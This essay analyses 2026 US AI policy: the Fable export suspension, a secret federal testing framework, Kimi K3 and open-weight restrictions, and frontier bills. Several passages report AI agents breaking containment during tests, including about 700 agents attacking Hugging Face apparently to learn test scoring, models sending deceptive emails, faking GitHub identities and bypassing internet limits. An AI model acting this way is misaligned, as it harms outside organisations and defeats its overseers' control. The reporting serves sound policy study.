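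Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the opposing argument that export controls have long covered software and intangible know-how, and that a frontier model, which has both civilian and military uses, is the kind of technology they exist to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. No judge had to decide, because the controls ended after 18 days. A challenge would have been difficult anyway, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the general statute under which companies sue federal agencies. Anthropic would have had to argue mainly that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

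Whether remote use of a model counts as an export is still unanswered. If it does, the department can already require a licence for almost any closed model with foreign users, without a new law from Congress. If only a transfer of weights counts, the department has little power over a hosted service.

### What the order proves about discretion

The June order is a strong example for people who distrust the state. A company cannot meet a standard it doesn't know, and an official who never has to give reasons can punish a firm he dislikes without admitting it. Other firms see this and learn to avoid displeasing officials. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models because the company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its Pentagon contract. In March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain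 risk, a step that a federal judge later called "Orwellian". Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. He also found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring the British from American models, as quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

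Free-market groups also argued that the order was bad security policy. The Cato Institute (2026) cited the security executive Katie Moussouris, who thought the kind of information Fable had revealed was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track, such as a chip with a serial number.

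I doubt the facts establish retaliation. OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, also held back a model, though after a request rather than an order. The controls on Anthropic ended within three weeks. But the critics have a sufficient complaint without proving retaliation, because nobody can rule it out while the reasons for the order are private.

Supporters of regulation blamed the same order on the lack of a law. Just Security argues that unless the government accepts broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off directives to use. On this view, officials who see something alarming will act with whatever powers they already have. A proper statute would specify how to test a model and how much risk is too much, which an export statute written for other purposes does not. Transformer concluded that AI licensing had arrived, but in a form nobody had asked for.

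The weak point in this argument is that officials already had a statute, the export act, and a new AI law would not repeal it. An administration in a hurry could ignore a slow civilian procedure and send another letter. For the argument to work, the new law would have to make its own procedure the only way to take a model off the market for safety reasons, perhaps with a short emergency power that a judge must review within days. Few people who made the argument in June mentioned this requirement.

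*Fable's Return and Fallout* comes from the newsletter of Andrew Ng, who opposed California's SB 1047 and sits on Amazon's board. It still questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, warning that only a few favoured models would get through. If they do intervene, it calls for a predictable process with known standards. Opponents and supporters of regulation were closer on this point than they had been over that bill.

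The order's defenders also have a serious case. Loveless describes the cautious course as stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. A foreign intelligence service that finds a way past the safeguards can collect serious flaws in American software over one weekend, and that, unlike a suspension, can't be reversed. If officials had waited for a hearing or published their concerns, they would have told attackers where to look. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Anthropic had said in April that this class of model was too dangerous for general release, so it could not claim surprise that the government took it seriously.

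That justifies deciding quickly and keeping the method secret, but not keeping the standard secret. Anthropic told the public on the night of the order that the problem was a suspected jailbreak, so the government could have said at least as much and added what a safe model would have to withstand. The need for speed also explains the first weekend much better than the following two weeks. And the order restricted access by nationality. Under its wording, an American criminal could use Fable, but the British testers who were finding its weaknesses could not.

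### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August. On 4 August the White House went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not publish the text. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, as saying that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

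Most of what is known comes from attendees and people they told. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term. It appears not to cover open-weight models. Companies hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, reviews it. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs every access.

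The framework may also restrict the company's employees from using the model while the government has it. This would be a new kind of rule, since neither California nor the European Union clearly limits internal use. If the reports are right, the voluntary American framework limits internal use for a month, but at the end of development, when employees may have been using earlier versions for some time.

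Both supporters and opponents of stricter rules criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of R Street, who wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's. Smaller developers worried that customers might come to prefer models the government has examined, because companies that weren't part of the discussions don't know how to get their models examined. According to Nolan's account, the list of trusted partners is also unknown, so the public cannot see which businesses get the strongest models early.

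### Who can do the testing

The value of a 30-day review depends on who carries it out, and CAISI is the obvious candidate. By May it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, but it has published few of them. This administration renamed it, and a later one could close it just as easily because it has no permanent basis in law. Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to become its director, but was out of the job four days later. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that the White House disliked his ties to Anthropic. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a government that rejects candidates on that ground will struggle to fill such posts.

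The June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered and gave the Commerce Secretary only a consulting role. That makes sense for secret cyber tests, where the NSA has expertise CAISI lacks, but it also moves the work into an agency that publishes even less than CAISI does. Representative Lori Trahan objected that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where outsiders can question it.

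Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded and more open than CAISI. The British government launched the institute's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, while Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. The British starting budget was about twelve times larger, though the two covered different periods. Davies announced his team's result on Fable's safeguards while the model was still on sale. The public learned CAISI's opinion of those safeguards through a paraphrase by Anthropic.

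The British institute has also published its own failures. During its cyber tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The testers had given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, and they do not fully understand why the models left the test environment. The disclosure is useful, and the incident is a warning to any less experienced agency that plans to test such models. The institute is skilled at testing, but it has no power to stop a model's release.

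The American workload could be considerable. Suppose each of the five leading developers submits a covered model every two months and the government keeps each for the full 30 days. That is

5 × 6 × 30 = 900 review-days a year,

or between two and three models under review at any moment. A team able to handle one at a time would get through about twelve a year out of thirty. The rest would wait, or go out untested with the government's knowledge.

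### Can a developer say no?

Testing is voluntary on paper, but the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". If the official who spoke to Axios was right, Anthropic declined a request to pause and received an export order three days after its launch. OpenAI received a request two weeks later and complied, and a developer that has watched both cases will not treat the next request as optional.

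A planned month of testing, some of which can overlap with other launch work, is much easier for a company to manage than an outage of unknown length. The threat of such an outage can therefore persuade companies to accept the 30-day review, even though Anthropic's models were off for only 19 days. A company that cared only about days on the market might still skip the review, even if it were certain to be punished in the same way. But Anthropic did not know on 12 June that it would get Fable back in July. Its customers lost a tool they had begun to build on, without notice, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

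It is unclear what a developer gets in return for giving up the month. Anthropic says it worked with the American government, among others, to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and the order that took models offline came anyway. Nothing in the June order protects a company that has taken part, and no account of the August framework mentions such protection. It would be fairer for the government to promise not to restrict a model over anything its reviewers had already seen and accepted, unless new evidence turned up.

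## July to November 2026: Kimi K3 and whether to restrict open weights

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June made Anthropic switch off its best models. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. Lawfare notes that the company promised customers access without borders. On 16 July another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, launched a stronger model, Kimi K3. Moonshot at first offered K3 only through its own service, then published the weights on 27 July.

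K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Demand was so high that Moonshot, which is short of computing power, had to pause new sign-ups, Graham Webster and Kevin Xu report in *Kimi's Tightrope*. Within a week, officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese open models and American companies were organising against them.

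### What worried Washington

K3's hacking ability was a smaller part of the complaint than one might expect. British and American government testers had examined the model before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that let an intruder run any code, while K3 did so with none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

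In one of ten attempts, though, K3 completed the whole simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack.

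Officials complained more about how Moonshot built the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports a second accusation, that Moonshot used Nvidia chips that American export rules keep from China. Nvidia's chief executive disputed that accusation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

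The public evidence for the distillation claim is thin. Fable was on sale for only eighteen days before K3's launch, three in June and fifteen after its return on 1 July. A developer could collect many answers in that time and use them late in training, but could hardly build a whole frontier model from them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at exploits than at other tasks. This would be consistent with how Fable's filters worked. They passed risky security questions to a weaker model, so anyone copying Fable's answers would have collected few good exploits.

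If Moonshot did smuggle chips or copy Fable, that would have been just as wrong if it had kept K3 closed, so restricting open weights is an odd way to punish either.

### How far open models trail

Closed models still lead, and the length of their lead matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones on 70 separate security tasks and on simulated networks. It put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

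| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate security tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| CAISI, reported by National Law Review | General ability | About 8 months for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 6 for GLM-5.2 |
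| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Security tasks | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

AISI's headline range slightly understates how far DeepSeek lags. On the simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best of its time. Many estimates also rely on public tests, which may understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that they understate it by almost a factor of two. Private tests could overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through hosting companies that may degrade them.

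How far open models lagged in the past also does not predict the next lag. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. K3 had not matched them by July, and AISI does not claim to know how soon an open model will.

### What defenders could finish by May

Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 1 January that can find and exploit flaws in most common software. An equally capable open model would arrive on 1 May, 120 days later, if open models lag by four months, or on 1 August, 212 days later, if they lag by seven.

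Defenders can't spend all of that time repairing things. Say the developer needs 30 days to vet security teams and give them access. Say also that those teams allow software makers the customary 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The fixes are then ready after 120 days, which leaves users

120 − 120 = 0 days

to install them in the first case and

212 − 120 = 92 days

in the second. Three months is plenty for a browser that updates itself. It is very little for a hospital whose scanners run old software that only the manufacturer may change. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities whom The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes, points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

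Publishing a fix also reveals the vulnerability to attackers. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Defenders would therefore benefit from using part of their lead to deliver fixes sooner after writing them. The developer can help by giving defenders the model before its release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Each month of early access adds a month to both sums.

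The calculation is much worse for biology. The United States authorised its first Covid vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, but still longer than either lag. AISI's figures cover only hacking, so the lag for biology could also differ.

### The letter and its signatures

On 24 July, American technology companies published a letter against restricting open weights. Early reports, including Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* on 27 July, mentioned "dozens" of signatories. There were 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) eventually reached 273. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend. Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, an American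 start-up that publishes its own open weights, never signed.

The letter defends open weights in general and does not mention China. Its best-supported argument is that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a capable model without paying frontier prices for every task. For example, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

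The letter also argues that open weights increase competition, since many companies can host the same model and undercut each other. K3 is a partial exception because Moonshot's licence requires any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling K3 as a service. Nearly every cloud company exceeds that threshold.

The signatories could have supported their point about customer control by citing the Fable outage three weeks earlier, since nobody can cut off a customer who holds the weights. At a summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had warned that if Washington could cut off access overnight, this would hurt American AI companies as well as their customers.

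The letter's claims about safety are weaker. It says that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that many outside researchers can find more weaknesses in an open model than its developer would alone. This has some merit. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits open models with showing how shallow trained refusals are, since researchers needed the weights to discover that they could remove refusals by changing one direction in a model's internal activity. But finding that weakness did not fix the copies people had already downloaded. The letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a sensible rule for a service, but NTIA had already admitted that proof of harm may come too late for published weights.

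### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop attackers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He most fears an authoritarian government with a more powerful model than any American one, and such a government might never publish that model. He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

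He agreed with the letter about access and customer control, and about competition in at least some uses. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more. Here he overstated the letter's claim, since it says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. His example is still strong: a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years.

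Both sides stand to gain from what they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, cloud companies rent out the servers, and start-ups get cheap models to build on. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei conceded that a ban would protect companies like his from competition. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Anthropic's actual proposal, mandatory testing, would also apply to its own models. These interests are a reason to check Anthropic's claims about biology and Nvidia's claims about competition, but the claims may be true whoever profits from them.

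### Distillation and the law

The two sides disagree less about distillation than their public quarrel suggested. The letter describes distillation as an ordinary technique for improving and evaluating models, and calls for targeted measures against unlawful copying. Amodei also wants targeted measures. The two sides differ mainly on how urgent the problem is.

Amodei argues that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it helps Chinese companies get around some of the chip controls and stay within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, distillation also leaves defenders less time. In September the National Security Agency and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York.

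A rule against copying a model is hard to write because copiers and heavy customers both send many questions. A ban on training with another model's outputs would also restrict ordinary research and many small American developers. Congressional investigators say Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to hide who was asking, and it makes more sense to target that conduct. American companies can close such accounts, but they will struggle to collect damages from a company in China. Sanctions would hurt more, so to impose them the government should have to show better evidence than it has made public about K3.

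### One rescue at Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights often cite a case from the same month. After closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the company used an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated.

The case shows that closed models can fail an honest defender in an emergency, but not how often they do, or whether attackers benefit more than defenders from the same open weights. Hugging Face employs people who know how to run large models, which most victims do not. The case is better evidence against a ban on Chinese models, because Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, and under a ban would have needed an American substitute during the break-in.

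### Could a ban work?

A "ban" on open weights could mean several things. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Congress might forbid American developers to publish weights, which would raise the same free-speech questions as the encryption cases. Or it might forbid American companies to host or use Chinese models, which is closer to what officials discussed in July.

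The usual objection to banning open weights is that they spread worldwide within minutes of release, so a ban would bind only the law-abiding. MacCarthy (2026) replies in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He argues that laws against guns and pirated films don't stop everyone either, but they push the trade underground, where ordinary companies won't go.

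The size of K3 supports him up to a point. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes and an H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so merely holding the model takes

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5,

or at least 20 processors. Few criminals own that. Moonshot's licence helps the regulator further, as Webster and Xu observe, since large American hosts now need a contract with Moonshot and the government could forbid them to sign one.

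But a foreign intelligence service owns plenty of processors, and a criminal can rent some in a country that ignores American law. The ban would also become less effective over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less. A ban on hosting would therefore keep a model from most American businesses, which nobody fears, and its only real security gain would be to delay some criminals for perhaps a year. MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities are the main gap and wants an agreement with China to close it.

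Export controls fit the problem even less well, because they mostly govern what leaves the United States, and K3 was coming in. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest is the supply of chips. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad, as Mint reported in *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The government can also control an American developer's weights before they are published. Once they are, they count as published information and the export rules no longer apply, according to *The open weight paradox*.

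### Does federal testing leave open models out?

MacCarthy mainly objects that the voluntary testing framework of August 2026 excludes open models. This is probably true, but officials have not publicly confirmed it. MacCarthy writes that the framework "apparently" excludes them, and The Next Web says "reportedly". The June order made coverage depend on how good a model is at hacking, so any exemption for open models must come from the unpublished framework.

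Opponents of testing open models say the tests are pointless because users can remove whatever safeguards the tests approve. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but a better answer is to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

A second objection is that testing would burden small developers. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including most of those from start-ups and universities. Another objection, that a test achieves nothing if nobody can act on a bad result, is harder to answer. The British and American testers published their findings on K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, but they had no power over the release. MacCarthy would make passing the tests a condition of selling in the United States. That might persuade Moonshot, which wants American revenue, but it would have little effect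 on a developer that gives its model away without seeking anything in return.

Even so, the reported exemption has its priorities backwards, since open weights cannot be recalled once they are released. American developers, at least, are within the government's reach. Meta, for instance, planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after the closed version 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Publishing the newer model's weights seems a poor reason to excuse it from an examination the older one would have faced.

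### Stages, schedules and subsidies

Several proposals would allow open weights under conditions. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* recommends tiers of release based on safety instead of a single choice between open and closed. Thinking Machines describes how this might work. A developer first gives security teams access to the model as a service, so they can find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders may then fine-tune it on the developer's machines, and vetted researchers may study its weights. Next, the public gets monitored access, which shows how people misuse the model while the developer can still block them. The developer publishes the weights last, and only if the evidence supports it.

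Thinking Machines published its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after internal tests, reviews by four outside organisations and an attempt to make the models dangerous by fine-tuning. It concluded that they added no material risk beyond existing open models. That baseline changes with every release, which is also a weakness of NTIA's test. The company admits that it has not settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or how to measure whether society is ready. It has a commercial interest in one of its middle stages, a fine-tuning service that it sells, though the stage makes sense regardless.

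Staged release gives defenders time only until someone else publishes an equally good model. If a Chinese company will do so in four months, an American developer's year-long staged release protects nobody after the fourth month. Thinking Machines recognises that the stages must move quickly, but four months is little time to vet defenders, let them work and study the results.

The leading developers have asked Congress for antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return, they be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Start-ups could then plan around American open-weight models, which are now released irregularly.

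By the proposal's own account, the models must be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' trade secrets. The lag between Chinese open models and the frontier makes these conditions hard to meet together. If that lag is four months, an American company that opened its best model after six months would release one already behind the Chinese models. To compete on quality, it would have to give away a model it was still selling, and antitrust protection may not be worth that much to it. A fixed schedule would also pressure the evaluators to finish on time.

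Public funding avoids that bargain. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the country's lead.

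### The House report and its critics

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that Chinese open models are widely used and hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, told investigators how they used the models. Price was a large part of the appeal, since American models cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to Uren's (2026) summary of the report.

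The committees would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and the sensitive functions of critical infrastructure such as power grids, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They do not want a general ban. The narrower rules are easy to enforce because the government would be choosing its own suppliers or regulating companies it already inspects. The committees also want a national programme to build American open models, with public computing power, federal customers and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access would amount to legal distillation by American developers, and Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it.

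The committee chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which rural phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. The comparison is only partly right, because a company can replace a model far more easily than a network of antennas, and downloaded weights on a private server don't send data to Beijing by themselves. But a model can behave badly in ways a buyer won't notice. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. The institute also says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor. Uren finds the House report vague about such risks and thinks dependence on cheap Chinese models is the greater risk.

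The Cato Institute objected in November to any restrictions on open models as a category. It argues that the greater danger now is that the government will damage innovation and liberty by favouring one way of developing AI. It also wrongly blames Anthropic's Claude for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out. The error doesn't affect the argument about liberty, but it makes Cato unreliable on what the attack showed. Cato agrees that Chinese models in some infrastructure may deserve scrutiny, so it could accept parts of the House report. Cato doesn't say how to deal with a model that could help someone make a weapon.

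The Chinese government may decide part of this question before the US government does. In July, China's Commerce Ministry discussed limiting overseas access to Chinese AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, including a possible ban on public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). On 16 October, the ministry proposed adding 40 items, including some AI models, to its list of controlled technologies and required exporters to register immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says it is unclear what counts as exporting a model.

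In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a paper on national independence in AI, CNAS says the draft rules may signal a shift away from China's long support for open models. Countries that turned to Chinese weights so that the United States couldn't cut off their access would keep the models they had already downloaded, but would still depend on a Chinese ministry for new ones.

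## July to December 2026: break-ins by AI agents and the bills that followed

The dispute over Kimi K3 was about a finished model that its developer had chosen to publish. In the same weeks, the public learned that American companies' models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, and that one of these models was never meant for release. By December, Congress had several bills on the subject but had passed none.

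### What the agents did

The worst known case began on 11 July 2026, when AI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Agents are models that use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the records for its *Brief independent investigation* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR's best guess was that the agents were mainly looking for information on how the test would be scored.

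On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. A Meta model had altered an outside company's systems during a security test. In September, the Press Trust of India reported, an OpenAI agent got past a limit on its internet access during a training run and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work with its most capable models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications in October.

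The damage was much smaller than in the catastrophes the statutes describe. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no incident the leading companies had disclosed by early November involved widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### Is release too late to begin?

People argued from these cases that governments have to know about training and internal use, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. They added that oversight that begins at release comes after that harm, and never covers a model that the developer doesn't release.

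The July attack fits the argument closely, because an internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of the damage. The federal testing framework introduced in August would have helped little, since companies hand over a model near the end of its development. Within days of the attack, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

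A notice that OpenAI was training a large model would not have stopped the attack on 11 July. A duty to report incidents would have started late, because OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until a week after the attack ended. New York's coming 72-hour rule, counted from that discovery, would have required a report by 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Notice to the government might have helped between 13 and 20 July, when Hugging Face had been attacked and OpenAI had not yet worked out that it was responsible. An official with a list of the companies running powerful agents, and a phone number for each, could have asked all of them to check their logs. This benefit is modest and depends on the list covering tests and internal use as well as training runs. Preventing the attack would have required stronger measures, such as a security standard for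 test environments and somebody entitled to inspect them.

### Courts, better tests and private inspectors

Opponents of new rules have three replies, and each has something to it.

Breaking into computers is already illegal, but the main federal computer-crime law mostly punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. A victim can instead sue for negligence if it can identify the attacker and show its losses. Members of both parties seem to think existing law leaves a gap. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan a CLAIM Act, which would let people hold the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. Liability has an advantage over a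 reporting rule because it lets the company decide how to prevent harm and makes it pay for getting that wrong. It works much less well when the harm is larger than the company could pay for.

The second reply is that the tests were badly set up, so the remedy is better engineering. Anthropic's account of its own cases supports this, as does the British AI Security Institute's trouble with its own tests in July. A government laboratory made the same kind of mistake as the companies, and more government testing would create more chances to make it. But a containment failure is a poor reason to leave containment unsupervised. People would not accept that argument from a laboratory that had let a virus escape, and in this case several developers had containment failures within a few months.

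Private evaluators could start sooner than any agency. In September Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, welcomes outside testing but doubts that it is enough. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". An evaluator who finds something alarming needs someone to tell and someone who can act on it, which is an argument for involving the government.

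### The companies ask for rules

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title resembled that of an employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He proposed evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic adopted the first proposal, the only one within its power. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would make the same commitment on evaluators.

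Amodei's stated reason was a fear that a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. He sees unreleased models, and the July attack makes his forecast easier to take seriously, though that attack involved 700 agents and only one company's servers. President Trump dismissed such appeals as "negative forces".

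The suspicion that rules benefit incumbents, familiar since 2023, returned immediately. A September paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of capture and "regulatory moats", and notes that the industry's own proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. A slowdown also commercially benefits whoever is ahead when it starts.

The bills' terms are better evidence about regulatory capture than the companies' motives. A law meant to shut out smaller competitors would put the same fixed cost on every developer, so that only rich ones could pay it. The main House bill instead puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and OpenAI still supports it. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA, the technology trade group, was not among the nine organisations whose praise for the bill Trahan's office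 published. This evidence suggests that capture is more likely to take the form of a mild federal law that replaces stricter state ones, which would benefit every large company and many small ones.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Trahan and Obernolte split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

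The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every covered developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register, publish a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. A "very large" developer must also hire a government-licensed evaluator and give it access to unredacted records at any time.

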